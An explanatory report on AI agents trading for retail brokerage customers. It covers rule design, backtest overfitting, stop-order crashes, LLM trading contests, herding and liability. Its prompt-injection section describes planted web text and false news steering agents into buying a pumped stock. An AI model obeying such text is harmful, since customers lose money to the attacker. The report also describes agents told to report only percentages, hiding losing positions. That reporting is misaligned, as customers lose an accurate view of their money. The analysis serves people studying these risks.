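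Longer delays expose the customer to larger price changes. Robinhood's agents can now trade crypto, which trades around the clock, so a proposed trade may go unanswered while the customer sleeps. For a coin with 60% annual volatility, the standard deviation of the price change over eight hours is about 1.8%, or $36 on a $2,000 order. A limit order would prevent the customer from paying more than the stated price, but the purchase might not go through if the price rises overnight.

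Delay is most dangerous when the order is meant to stop a loss. The agent proposes the sale because the price is already falling, and the price may keep falling while the agent waits for the customer to respond. To avoid this delay, the customer can approve a stop order when buying the stock, so that the broker can sell later without asking again.

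## Conditional automation by rules the customer sets

A stop order is a simple form of conditional automation, and language models let customers set much more complex rules in plain English. But nobody reconsiders the trade when a rule triggers an order, so the rule has to be right beforehand, even for situations the customer didn't foresee.

### From a wish to a rule

The instruction "Buy the dip on tech stocks" is too vague to automate. Public (2026) uses this example in a customer guide to show how its AI asks for missing details: which assets, what percentage fall counts as a dip, which account, how much money, and whether to trade immediately or at a set time. A finished rule needs a trigger, an action, a size and a stopping condition.

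| Part | What it settles | One possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What has to happen, and how to measure it | Nvidia closes at least 3% below the previous day's close |
| Action | What to trade, and with which type of order | Buy Nvidia with a market order at the next opening |
| Size | How much to trade each time | $100 |
| Stopping condition | How often the rule may fire, and when it ends | Once a day, until it has spent $1,000 or the year ends |

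The stopping condition is the easiest part of a rule to forget. The questions in Public's guide don't cover how often a rule may fire or when it should end. The guide does recommend boundaries, such as reinvesting at most $2,000 of dividends each quarter, but another of its sample prompts invests a further $5,000 in Nvidia "anytime" the stock drops 3% during the day, with no cap.

An AI can also read an instruction as a different trade from the one the customer meant. One sample prompt in the guide is a request to "generate $2,000 in protective put premiums" if the VIX, an index of expected market volatility, rises above 25. A put option gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price, and the premium is what the buyer pays for it. A customer who wants protection buys puts. "Generating" premiums would normally mean selling puts, which brings in $2,000 but leaves the customer with larger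 losses if the market falls. The customer has to check the finished plan to see whether the AI took the request to mean buying or selling.

That prompt also does not specify which puts to trade. If the approved plan names the contracts, or a formula for picking them, the rule is still conditional automation. If a model picks them after the trigger, the customer has granted a wider degree of authority.

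### Compiled and interpreted rules

The model translates a compiled rule into fixed logic once, and ordinary software then checks and carries it out. With an interpreted rule, the model rereads the customer's sentence at each run, looks up the price and works out what to do. The model might therefore measure a 2% fall from the previous day's close on Monday but from the day's high on Tuesday.

Public turns a customer's typed instructions into a fixed plan. According to Public's *Agents* help pages, an approved plan runs "the same way every time", but the conversation that produces the plan "is not deterministic", so a customer who types the same sentence twice could get two different plans. Checking the sentence isn't enough, and Public tells customers to review both the description and the workflow before activating a plan.

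If the model misunderstands the customer when it compiles a rule, the software repeats the mistake at every run. The customer can at least find the mistake by reading the plan, and it stays fixed once corrected. A rule the model interprets anew at each run can work for weeks and then fail.

Even rare misreadings matter when a model checks a customer's rule often. Suppose a model misreads an instruction once in 1,000 runs, and runs once a minute through the 390 minutes of a US trading day. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one that day is 1 − 0.999³⁹⁰, or about 32%. The 1-in-1,000 rate is hypothetical, and many misreadings would not lead to a trade.

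Real error rates are hard to find. CrossTrade, a company that connects AI to trading accounts, warns in its *AI Trading Agents Disclaimer* that an agent may ignore instructions to stop trading or to confirm first, but the disclaimer is meant to limit liability and contains no measurements. Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* reports that in recent real-money contests, leading models made very different decisions when given the same instructions. Because those models were choosing their own trades, their disagreement is weak evidence of how reliably one model would follow a narrow rule.

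None of the ten tools that Robinhood first gave outside agents could store a custom rule with the broker, so the customer's AI application had to keep the instruction and run it again each time. The agent can still leave part of the job to fixed software. If a stock closed at $100, the agent could place a limit order the next morning to buy one share at $98, valid for that day only. The broker's system would then buy the share only if the price fell 2%, and it could buy only once.

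Some rules can be only partly compiled into fixed checks, and the rest must be interpreted. Public's guide lists a rule, marked "coming soon", that reacts when a stock "is rumored to join the S&P 500". Software can compare a price with a number, but this rule requires a judgement about whether an article amounts to a rumour. Public's sample rule only adds the stock to a watchlist, so a wrong judgement loses no money. If the same trigger were attached to a purchase, a false story could cause a trade.

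### How Public's Agents run

Public calls each automated plan an Agent. After the setup conversation, the customer sees a preview with a title, a description and the workflow, and taps "Create & Activate" to start the Agent. Public says the triggers include one-day price moves, technical indicators, dividends and dates in the economic calendar. Agents can also move cash between the customer's Public accounts, which Robinhood's first set of tools did not allow.

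Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement* states that, once the customer activates an Agent, the firm will not alert them before a trade or wait for their confirmation, and that nobody can reverse an executed transaction. The customer can pause an Agent instantly, and edits apply from the next run.

The plan also needs instructions for when the market is closed or trading in the stock is halted. If the trigger occurs while the market is closed, the Agent queues the order for the next session unless the customer has restricted it to regular hours. If trading in the stock is halted, the Agent skips the run, according to Public. A queued purchase can therefore go through at a price far from the one that triggered it, and a rule meant to sell in a panic may not sell in time.

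### "Buy $100 every time the price decreases 2%"

Robinhood's sample instruction is to buy $100 of a stock every time its price falls 2% or more in a day. It has a trigger, an action and a size, but no stopping condition.

Suppose the stock starts at $100 and falls 3% a day for ten days, and the rule buys once a day at the closing price. It buys ten times and spends $1,000. The last $100 is still worth $100 at the end, the $100 before it is worth $97, and so on back to the first purchase:

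$100 × (1 + 0.97 + 0.97² + … + 0.97⁹) ≈ $875

The customer has lost about $125, although the rule worked perfectly. Spending the whole $1,000 at the first day's close would have been worse, leaving shares worth about $760. But the rule keeps buying as long as the stock falls. After twenty such days, the customer would have spent $2,000 on shares worth about $1,521.

Now suppose the software checks the rule every minute, with no daily cap. The price drops 2% below the previous close and stays there for an hour. The condition is true at each of 60 checks, so the software buys 60 times and spends $6,000. In an account holding $1,250, roughly the average for Robinhood's agentic accounts, the cash would run out after 12 minutes.

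This happens because the rule buys whenever the price *is* below a level, rather than only when it *falls* below it. A rule that fires only on the crossing would buy once during that hour, but it could still buy repeatedly if the price hovered around the level and crossed it ten times in an afternoon. A cap of one purchase a day solves both problems, and a cap on total spending also limits purchases during the long decline.

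The broker's check on buying power is a weak substitute for these caps. Public's Agents skip a purchase when the account can't pay for it, but Public says they use margin by default in accounts that have it enabled. In those accounts, a repeating rule could spend borrowed money after the customer's cash runs out.

Selling rules can repeat too. Public's guide suggests selling half of a Bitcoin holding if the price drops more than 10% in a single day. If such a rule fired three times that day, selling half of what remained each time, the customer would be left with 12.5% of the original holding instead of 50%. The approved plan has to make clear that the sale happens only once.

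### Rules that collide or outlive their purpose

A customer can run any number of Agents on the same holding, and Public warns that each one follows its own plan independently. Suppose a customer with the 2% rule adds a second Agent that sells all the shares whenever the price is below $80. In the ten-day decline, the price falls to about $78 on the eighth day, which triggers both Agents. If the purchase comes first, the second Agent sells the new shares moments later. If the sale comes first, the customer ends the day with $100 of a stock they meant to sell completely. The same thing can happen on the ninth and tenth days.

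Each rule makes sense on its own, so reviewing them separately wouldn't reveal the conflict. Public suggests planning how the Agents work together, for example by letting one run only if the other hasn't been triggered. Here the customer could also stop the buying rule at $80.

Rules can also become outdated. Under Public's agreement, an Agent runs until the customer or Public stops it, and the customer has to judge whether it still suits their circumstances. When an account lacks the cash for a purchase, the Agent skips it and tries again the next time the conditions are met. A customer who deposits money for next month's rent could find that an old rule has invested it.

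Changes in the stock itself can have a similar effect. In a four-for-one split, each $200 share becomes four $50 shares, and the owner's wealth doesn't change. But the condition for a rule to buy below $150 is now always met, unless the broker adjusts it. If the rule had an expiry date, the customer would have to look at it again.

### SoFi's Composer and target holdings

Composer, which SoFi acquired before launching it under its own name, offers strategies called symphonies, which mostly specify what the customer should hold instead of what to buy each time. In one example Composer gives, a symphony holds one exchange-traded fund (ETF, a fund that trades like a share) in normal conditions and switches to another when the S&P 500 has dropped at least 5% over five days.

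The customer assembles a symphony from blocks, or has the AI do it. An IF/ELSE block chooses between two branches, a filter ranks a list of assets and keeps the top few, and a weight block divides the money among them. A filter might pick the five stocks with the highest returns over ten days. The customer doesn't know in advance which five it will pick, but the same data always produce the same five, so this is still conditional automation.

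A rule that sets a target holding largely avoids the runaway purchases of the 2% rule. If the condition stays true, the account already holds what the rule requires, so checking again leads to little or no further buying. The symphony also trades only with the money the customer has allocated to it.

Fixed logic can still give different results when the inputs differ slightly. In one of Composer's examples, a symphony takes one branch if a technology fund's ten-day return is above 7% and the other if it is 6.99%. Composer's *Backtest Basics* says that in volatile markets, two copies of the same symphony may produce different decisions because they use different real-time quotes.

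SoFi contrasts Composer with tools in which AI continuously makes trading decisions. Composer's main selling point is that customers can see how a strategy works and run a backtest, a simulation on historical prices, before committing money. Public's help pages list backtesting as not yet available. A backtest can expose a rule that trades far more often than the customer expected, or one that would have lost half the account in a past crash. It is much less reliable as evidence of future profit.

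### Choosing the best of many backtests

If 1,024 trading rules have no predictive power and each has an even chance of beating the market in any year, about 512 will beat it in the first year, about 256 will beat it in both of the first two years, and about one will beat it in all of the first ten. Someone who sorts the rules by past results will find that one at the top of the list, but its chance of beating the market next year is still 50%.

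This is called backtest overfitting. *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* (Bailey, Ger and colleagues, 2014) describes how a computer can try thousands or even billions of variations of a strategy on the same historical data and pick the best, which then often performs very poorly on other data. A chat interface makes it easy to do this by accident, because each time a customer asks for the backtest with a 4% trigger instead of 3%, or with a different fund, they add another variation to choose from.

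Composer customers can also choose strategies built by other people. SoFi describes a customer searching more than 2,000 of these, reviewing how one would have performed and deploying it "within seconds". If 2,000 independent strategies had no skill, and their yearly returns varied around the market's with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the best would be expected to beat the market by about 34 points in a one-year backtest by luck. Many community strategies are variations on each other, so the lead due to luck should be smaller in practice. A longer backtest would also reduce it, but Composer defaults to one year.

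Composer warns customers about overfitting and tells them to be suspicious of oddly precise conditions, such as a 19-day indicator exceeding 77.31%, and of strategies that switch into an asset just before it soars. It also marks the date of a symphony's last edit. Composer calls results after that date "out of sample" because nobody could have tuned the rule to those prices, but the label doesn't mean that anyone ran the strategy with real money.

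This is a useful safeguard against tuning, but it doesn't remove the effect of choosing a strategy by its past returns. Composer's *Custom Exposures*, a page for one community strategy, advertises an out-of-sample return of about 377% a year, against about 15% for the S&P 500, with a last edit in November 2024. The builder can't have fitted the rule to prices after that date, but a customer who finds it by looking for the highest return among thousands of strategies is still choosing it after its results are known. This strategy also trades volatile stocks and leveraged funds, which can produce extreme results in either direction.

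Composer's backtests can differ from live results because they use daily closing prices, while live decisions use quotes from during the trading day. The backtests also leave out the $40 monthly subscription by default. That comes to $480 a year, so a $5,000 account must earn 9.6% a year just to cover it.

### Stop orders on 6 May 2010 and 24 August 2015

A clearly worded rule that fires only once and needs no backtest can still do harm. Stop orders have caused harm on a large scale because an ordinary stop order sets the price that triggers the sale but not the price the customer receives.

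On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indexes dropped more than 5% in five minutes and then recovered almost entirely within 90 seconds. In *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure*, a speech she gave as chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Schapiro (2010) said that more than $2 billion of individual investors' stop orders were triggered in the half hour around the crash. She calculated that these investors would have lost more than $200 million compared with that day's close if each order had sold at 10% below the closing price, a figure she chose for illustration.

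FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports from the official investigation that more than 98% of shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. that afternoon sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. A few sold for a penny. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after 324 securities had moved by over 60%, but Schapiro told Marketplace (2011) that many more investors had sold at unreasonably low prices and that their trades stood.

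Regulators responded with automatic trading pauses for individual stocks, but stop orders failed customers again on 24 August 2015. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that the most heavily traded S&P 500 fund was already more than 5% below its previous close before regular trading began. In the first 15 minutes, more than 20% of S&P 500 companies traded over 10% below their previous close, according to SEC figures in CFA Institute's *Did Investor Stop Orders or Liquidity Disincentives Cause Aug ’15 Flash Crash?* (2016). There were 1,278 trading halts that day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* describes an adviser whose stop orders, set to sell after a 15% fall, sold after a fall of about 30%.

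It is less certain how much stop orders contributed to the fall. An executive of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) said market orders there rose sixfold in the first half hour, but Markets Media's *Industry Seeks to Short Stop Orders* notes that the SEC's initial research did not identify where the extra orders came from. NYSE later listed ending its acceptance of stop orders among its reforms in *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*.

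A customer can set a minimum sale price by using a stop-limit order instead of an ordinary stop order. Suppose someone owns 20 shares bought at $100, with a stop at $85, and the price jumps straight from $90 to $70. An ordinary stop order sells at about $70, for a loss of $600 instead of the planned $300. A stop-limit order with a minimum of $83 doesn't sell at $70. If the price soon returns to $90, the customer has avoided selling at $70. If the company has collapsed and the price falls further to $20, the customer still owns all 20 shares and has lost $1,600.

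## Full delegation of trading decisions

Under full delegation, the customer gives the agent a goal and some money, and the agent makes every trading decision after that. The stop-limit order in the last example stays unfilled at $70 whether the price fell because of a false rumour or because the company is going bankrupt. The agent could instead read the news and decide whether to sell.

### From a goal to a trade

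Suppose a customer puts $1,250 into an agent's account, turns approvals off and types "make this grow". The agent then works through a cycle.

1. It gathers information, such as the account's cash and holdings, recent prices, company reports and news.
2. It forms a view, for instance that a chip maker's next earnings will be better than other investors expect.
3. It decides how much to buy.
4. It sends the order.
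5. It reviews the result and decides whether to hold, sell or buy more.
6. It starts again, either when the customer next gives an instruction or when a schedule triggers another run.

The size of a trade can matter as much as the view behind it. Take a simplified bet that wins or loses the whole amount staked. The Kelly criterion, a formula for the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run, sets the stake at 2*p* − 1 of the account, where *p* is the chance of winning. An agent that believes it wins 60% of the time would stake 20%. If it really wins 52% of the time, 50 bets would typically bring 26 wins and 24 losses, leaving

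1.2²⁶ × 0.8²⁴ ≈ 0.54

or 54% of the starting money. The agent was right more often than wrong and still lost almost half the account. With the correct stake of 4%, the same wins and losses would have produced a gain of about 4%.

The review step is difficult for a different reason. A profitable trade may have been a bad decision that turned out well, so an agent that adjusts its strategy after every result may be learning from luck. In Entrepreneur's *Robinhood CEO Says ‘Everyone’ Should Use This Method to Work*, Vlad Tenev explains that agents can keep working overnight only if they can test their own work, but he was talking mainly about software, where test results are usually clear.

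The agent also needs a record of its earlier reasoning. If the memory of Robinhood's in-app agent contains a purchase but not the reason for it, the model may sell the shares in the next run.

### Robinhood with approvals off

A customer fully delegates trading decisions in the agent's account to Robinhood's in-app agent by turning approvals off, giving it only a goal, and setting no cap on trade size. The agent's tools still limit what it can do. Finder reports that Robinhood's agents can trade stocks, options and crypto, but cannot combine several contracts in one options order, or transfer, stake or lend crypto.

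A customer who turns approvals off also may not see the quotes and disclosures that normally appear before a trade, according to Robinhood's employee-testing terms. These remain available elsewhere in the account, but the agent may have traded by the time the customer reads them.

Loops would make this kind of trading continuous. Robinhood (2026) gives two examples: a morning check that trades when certain conditions are met, and an overnight strategy that looks for opportunities. The first could be conditional automation if the customer fixes the conditions and the trade. The second is full delegation unless the customer adds limits. Loops had not launched by mid-November. Until they do, a customer who wants an agent to trade on a schedule has to connect an outside agent and have the AI application run it repeatedly.

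Robinhood also plans to introduce weekend trading in selected stocks and funds early next year, subject to regulatory review. Agents could then react to Saturday's news the same day. Fewer people trade at weekends, so the gap between buying and selling prices tends to be wider, which would make mistakes more expensive to reverse.

### eToro's Agent Portfolios

eToro customers can connect an outside agent to a separate portfolio inside their account, with a minimum of $200. eToro's *For the First Time, You Can Let Your AI Agent Trade* describes one early tester who gave an agent $1,000. The agent watches the VIX volatility index and moves into defensive investments when the index rises above 25 and back into shares when it falls below 20. This is conditional automation if the tester named the defensive investments, but the agent has more authority if it chooses them itself. Other testers let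 agents maintain portfolios around a theme, such as AI infrastructure, and adjust them as prices move.

According to eToro's *Agent Portfolio Skill*, a file of instructions for the customer's agent, the agent trades the portfolio's virtual balance, which starts at $10,000, and eToro copies each position in proportion with the customer's real money. If the customer has invested $2,000, a $500 purchase by the agent becomes a real purchase of $100.

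The March version of the file tells the agent to ask the customer before each trade unless the customer wants regular rebalancing. The agent could still trade without asking in other cases, because it already has a key that can place trades.

eToro also tells the agent to report percentages instead of dollar amounts and not to show the profit or loss on individual positions. A customer who asks the agent how things are going might therefore hear that the portfolio is up 2.1% without learning that one position has lost heavily.

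The agent's authority also depends on which key the customer gives it. eToro prefers a key made for the portfolio, but customers can instead give the agent a key to their main account with permission to make changes, which the agent uses to create a portfolio. The main-account key may expose more than the money set aside for the agent. eToro's *AI-managed portfolios with token delegation* describes the permissions as limited and revocable, but customers get that protection only if they give the agent the portfolio key.

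### Reasons to let the agent decide

A person with a job cannot follow 30 companies all day. If ten of them publish results on the same evening, an agent can read every report before the market opens. Tenev also points out that agents can work around the clock and trade several kinds of asset at once. This attention could be valuable to customers who would otherwise ignore their investments for years, especially if the agent catches a simple problem, such as a portfolio that has come to depend on one stock.

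Agents also trade faster than people, though not necessarily as fast as professional firms, which can trade in a fraction of a second. eToro allows 20 trading requests a minute and instructs an agent that has sold shares to wait 60 seconds for updated figures before buying others. A rebalancing with five sales and five purchases therefore takes at least a minute and a half, but the agent can do it while the customer is asleep.

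An agent also doesn't worry about losses. In the crashes of 2010 and 2015, a system that compared the sudden fall in prices with the news might have waited instead of selling at the bottom. But language models learn from human writing, including panicked writing, and an agent that reads alarming headlines may sell because of them. The customer can also panic and switch the agent off.

Robinhood says agents give customers tools that only professionals used to have. Its Agent Apps sell data from 11 companies, including options activity, satellite images and social media trends. Most cost between $5 and $10 a month after a free trial. One $10 subscription costs 9.6% of a $1,250 account each year. Other customers can buy the same data, and professional investors may already have it, so access alone doesn't give anyone an edge. In July, The Information still described the size of any edge as a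 key question for Robinhood's business.

Tenev himself doubts the simplest version of full delegation, in which customers tell their agents to "go out and make me money". The Daily Upside's *Good Vibes* quotes him as saying that this is "unlikely to be the best strategy" if everyone does it. He expects traders to compete by writing better strategies in English.

### What "grow my account" leaves out

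The word "grow" does not specify how much risk to take. The table shows what would happen to $1,000 over ten years in a diversified portfolio with expected growth of 7% a year and volatility of 15%, and in a very volatile one with expected growth of 12% and volatility of 60%. It assumes continuous compounding and returns that are independent across periods and follow the standard lognormal model.

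| | Diversified portfolio | Volatile portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Average result | $2,014 | $3,320 |
| Middle result (half do better, half worse) | $1,800 | $549 |
| Chance of ending below $1,000 | 11% | 62% |

An agent that maximises average return would choose the more volatile of two portfolios if a few very large gains raised its average above the other's, even if most customers who held it would lose money. Either portfolio is a defensible way to follow the instruction "grow my account", so a customer who has not mentioned risk has left the choice to the agent.

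The goal also leaves out when the customer will need the money, which the agent can't tell from the account balance. Someone investing for retirement can wait for prices to recover after a fall, while someone who needs the $1,250 for rent in six weeks should probably not own shares at all.

An agent that decides when to sell also has to account for tax. In the United States, investors pay ordinary income tax rates on profits from shares held for a year or less, and usually lower rates after that. For a customer in the 24% federal bracket, selling at a $1,000 profit typically costs $240 in tax after 11 months and $150 after 13 months. An agent that considers only the account balance would miss this difference, because the tax is due later.

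Under the US wash-sale rule, an investor who sells a stock at a loss and buys it again within 30 days generally cannot deduct the loss at that time. The rule can apply even if the customer sells the stock in one account and the agent buys it in another. Robinhood's agents can check the customer's other Robinhood accounts, but not accounts at other brokers.

A careful agent would ask about all this, but eToro does not require it to. eToro instructs the agent to ask for the portfolio's name, the amount to invest, how the customer wants the portfolio built and, if unclear, whether to seek approval before trading. The customer need only give "general guidance" on the strategy.

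More detailed requests can still leave the agent a lot to decide. One of Robinhood's sample instructions is for a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain". "Little-known" could mean a profitable manufacturer that rarely makes the news or a tiny company with almost no sales. The tiny company is riskier, and its shares may be hard to sell.

A goal with a deadline can encourage reckless trading even if the agent understands the goal perfectly. Suppose the customer asks for a 10% gain by Friday and the account is down 5% on Thursday. A cautious portfolio will almost certainly miss the target but a large bet on one stock might reach it, so an agent designed only to reach the target will make the bet.

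### Pausing an agent after it has traded

Suppose an agent with $1,250 buys $400 of a small company's shares in each of three runs, a minute apart. The customer notices the third alert and pauses the agent. The account still holds the shares it bought for $1,200, and the customer has to decide whether to sell them. If the price has fallen 8%, selling realizes a $96 loss.

Pausing the agent can add a risk. If it was watching the shares and planning to sell them after a bad announcement, nobody is watching them once it is paused. The customer also has to cancel any open orders separately. Robinhood warns that AI strategies may move quickly and be difficult to monitor or stop in real time.

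If a trade looks wrong, Robinhood's support team can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did. That comparison works well for "Buy $200 of Ford stock" but is much less useful for "make this grow", because almost any purchase is consistent with that request. Under Robinhood's terms, the customer bears the loss either way.

### How language-model agents have traded

The best-known contest with real money was Alpha Arena, which the research company Nof1 ran from mid-October to 3 November 2025. Six models each received $10,000 and the same instructions. They traded crypto perpetual futures, which are contracts that track a coin's price, never expire and let traders use borrowed money. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek V3.1 about 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 31%, Grok 4 lost 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 57% and GPT-5 lost 63%. Overall, the six models lost about $17,000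 of their combined $60,000, or 28%.

These results included exchange fees. Nof1 reported that in its earlier trials, agents had traded so often for such small gains that fees dominated the results. In a follow-up with US stocks, the winner of the first contest lost money, and only an experimental version of Grok made money overall.

Academic tests have mostly used simulated money. *StockBench* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave each model $100,000 to trade 20 large US companies from March to June 2025. Most models struggled to beat buying and holding the same shares, although some had smaller falls from their account's highest value. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran 21 models for 50 days on live prices and found that high scores on a general ranking of chatbots did not predict good trading. *AI-Trader* (Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on US shares, Chinese shares and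 crypto, and found that most had poor returns and weak risk control.

In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025), Li, Kim and colleagues used their testing system, FINSABER, to retest strategies that had looked impressive in earlier papers. On about two decades of data and more than 100 stocks, most of the strategies' advantage disappeared. They were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones, which weakens the argument that agents handle crashes better than people do.

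| Test | Period | Money | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first contest | Under 3 weeks, 2025 | Real, $10,000 per model | The other models | 2 of 6 made money |
| StockBench | 4 months, 2025 | Simulated, $100,000 per model | Buying and holding the same shares | Most models struggled to do better |
| LiveTradeBench | 50 days, 2025 | Simulated | Models' general chatbot rankings | Rankings did not predict returns |
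| AI-Trader | Late 2025 | Simulated | Three different markets | Most had poor returns and weak risk control |
| FINSABER | About 20 years of past data | Simulated | Buying and holding, older trading rules | Earlier advantages mostly disappeared |

All these models are now old, and their 2025 results are a poor guide to the returns of the newer models that Robinhood offers, which may read company reports and follow instructions much better than GPT-5 did. Robinhood could provide better evidence by publishing the after-cost returns of its customers' agentic accounts, but the figures it has promoted are for the number of accounts, tool use and trading volume.

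Newer models won't make short contests more informative. Suppose an agent is skilled enough to beat the market by 5 percentage points a year on average, and its yearly lead varies with a standard deviation of 20 points. Over 50 trading days, its expected lead is 1 point, while the standard deviation due to luck is

20 × √(50 ÷ 252) ≈ 8.9 points.

With 21 equally unskilled and independent agents, luck alone would be expected to put the best one about 17 points ahead. Showing that the skilled agent's average lead differs from zero, at the usual statistical standard, would take roughly 64 years. Running the same model many times would show how much its decisions vary, but every run would face the same market, so this can't replace a longer test. A short contest is more useful for spotting agents that borrow heavily or trade constantly, because those habits can do visible damage within days.

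### Trading too often

Frequent trading reduced human investors' returns long before AI agents. *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) studied 66,465 households that held shares through a large American discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year after costs, while the market returned 17.9%. The average household earned 16.4% and replaced about three quarters of its shares each year.

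The frequent traders lost out mainly because of costs. Commissions were high in the 1990s, but Robinhood now charges none on stocks, so the 6.5-point gap does not apply directly to today's customers. Investors still pay the spread, the difference between the buying and selling price.

The yearly cost of trading, as a share of the account, is turnover (the value traded divided by the value of the account) multiplied by the cost per dollar traded. An agent that buys $1,250 of shares each morning in a $1,250 account and sells them each afternoon has a turnover of 2 a day, or 504 a year. If each trade costs 0.05% of its value, the agent has to earn about 25% a year to break even. With one such round trip a month, the cost would be 1.2% a year.

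Robinhood's figures allow a very rough estimate of how much customers with agents trade. Dividing the $1.6 billion of trading by the $250 million in agentic accounts gives a turnover of about 6.4 in less than six months. The average household in Barber and Odean's study had a turnover of roughly 1.5 in a year, counting purchases and sales. The comparison is crude because agentic balances have changed over time and the trading volume may count options at the value of the underlying shares. The volume also includes trades that customers approved or requested themselves.

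An agent with full control may trade too often. It can trade every minute, and a model that has just researched a company may treat doing nothing as a failure to help. The customer may also pay for the research. Roberts reports that Robinhood's executives expect the cost of running the models to be negligible for most transactions, but heavy research could make it larger. Spending $5 on research for a $200 purchase costs the customer 2.5% before the price moves.

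### Planted instructions and false news

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives both the customer's instruction and the contents of web pages as text. If a page contains a hidden sentence telling any trading agent to buy shares in a particular company, the model may follow it. Developers can train models to resist such attacks and filter what they read, but neither measure stops every attack.

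Mao and colleagues describe how an attack on the model's reasoning can cause an unauthorised trade, even if every later part of the system works correctly. The broker receives a valid order from an agent with permission to trade, so it has no obvious reason to refuse. They describe 12 ways an attack on one part of a system can harm another, and mark three as more speculative because fewer studies or incidents directly support them.

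An attacker can profit without withdrawing money from the customer's account. Suppose someone owns 100,000 shares of an obscure company at $2 each and plants text that makes many agents buy the stock. If the purchases push the price to $2.60 and the attacker can sell at that price, the profit is $60,000. When the buying stops and the price returns to $2, an agent that spent $1,250 at $2.60 has lost about $288 of its owner's money. Robinhood prevents agents from transferring funds, but that would not stop this attack.

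False news can have the same effect without any hidden instruction. An agent told to act on news follows its instructions when it buys a stock after reading about a takeover, even if the takeover was invented. Checking a second website helps only if that site did not copy the story from the first. One data service planned for Robinhood's agents tracks stocks that are becoming popular on social media, where people who want to raise a stock's price can easily post.

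Added tools and memory can also carry bad information. According to Robinhood's employee-testing terms, third-party skill packs, which can add data and instructions, go through an approval process, but Robinhood does not independently verify their content. An agent's memory could make an attack last longer. If the agent stores the false claim that a company has won a large contract, it may buy the company's stock again next week without revisiting the page.

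The harm a planted article can do depends on the customer's instructions. In the chip-maker example, with $1,000 in the account, an agent following a fixed rule to buy $100 of Nvidia at $150 would not act on a planted article about another company. An agent restricted to five chip makers and $300 a week could still fall for a false story about one of the five, but hard limits would stop it from buying anything else or spending more. An agent with full delegation could put the whole $1,000 into the stock the attacker is promoting.

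### When many agents make the same trade

One agent with $1,250 hardly affects the market, but many agents acting alike could. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, has warned that AI-driven trading could amplify shocks if investors' systems react similarly. She sits on the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which makes the same argument in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). If many firms rely on the same few models or data sources, they may hold similar investments and sell them at the same time. Each sale lowers the price, which gives other firms another reason to sell.

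The agents do not have to communicate. Suppose 10,000 agents each make an error with standard deviation σ when judging a stock. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel out, and the standard deviation of the average error is only 0.01σ. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3, it is

σ × √(0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.55σ

or about 55 times as large. Adding more agents barely reduces it, because they share part of the same mistake.

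Several features of the current services could increase this correlation. Robinhood offers GPT-6 Luna for free, which gives customers a reason to choose the same model, and they can also subscribe to the same data. eToro's new app lets investors build or copy agents that trade continuously, according to FinTech Global's *etoro unveils AI-first app with proactive agent Tori*. Investors who copy the same agent make similar trades.

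By contrast, the very different results in Alpha Arena suggest that a market with a variety of models may be less prone to herding. But the contest provides little evidence about how thousands of copies of the same model would trade after reading the same news.

Breeden's warning is mainly about the financial system and the firms in it, and is not evidence that retail agents have caused a crash. The $250 million in Robinhood's agentic accounts is tiny beside the hundreds of billions of dollars of US shares that change hands each day, but agents could more easily move the share prices of small companies. If 1% of Robinhood's roughly 200,000 agentic customers had agents that each put $500 into the same stock, they would spend $1 million, which could move the price sharply if only $300,000 of the shares normally trade in a day. Agents told to find little-known companies are more likely to pick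 such stocks.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* links this risk to how varied the AI models are, how directly their outputs become orders, and how much they depend on the same infrastructure. Regulators could usefully measure all three. But the argument is theoretical, and the paper's own test of how markets reacted to announcements about AI agents does not validate its full theoretical model.

Trading algorithms can also learn to cooperate without being told to. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which a few traders had private information about an asset. Each trader was a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns to repeat actions that have earned good rewards. Competing traders would normally trade aggressively on such information, which moves the price and reduces their profits. The algorithms learned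 to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have under competition, without communicating or intending to collude.

The algorithms learned to avoid aggressive trading in two ways. In some markets, each algorithm traded gently until it inferred from the price that others were trading aggressively, and then it did the same. The threat of lower profits deterred them all from trading aggressively first. In noisier markets, an aggressive trade sometimes lost money by chance, and the algorithm stopped trying it. All the algorithms became overcautious in this way, so they all earned more. Dou and colleagues call this second mechanism artificial stupidity.

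The simulation shows that banning communication between algorithms would not be enough to prevent collusion, but it does not show that Robinhood's agents collude, because its traders differed from typical retail agents. The simulated traders had private information, could move the price and learned by repeatedly facing the same rivals. A typical retail agent has public information, a small account and a language model trained for many other tasks. Retail customers are more likely to lose money from such collusion than to profit from it. In markets like the simulated one, informed traders profit at the expense of people who trade without their information, and trading less aggressively lets them keep more of that profit.

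## Who answers for the trade

When an agent's trade goes wrong, the customer bears the loss first, because the money was in the customer's account. Whether the customer can recover any of it from the broker or the model company depends largely on a legal distinction that predates AI, between executing a trade the customer decided on and exercising discretion. A broker exercises discretion when it decides on a trade without asking the customer first, and it then takes on extra duties.

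### Execution and discretion in US law

Under Rule 3260 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, a broker may not exercise discretion in a customer's account until the customer has authorized a named individual in writing and the firm has accepted the account in writing. The firm must then promptly approve each discretionary order in writing and review the account often enough to catch trading that is excessive for the customer's means.

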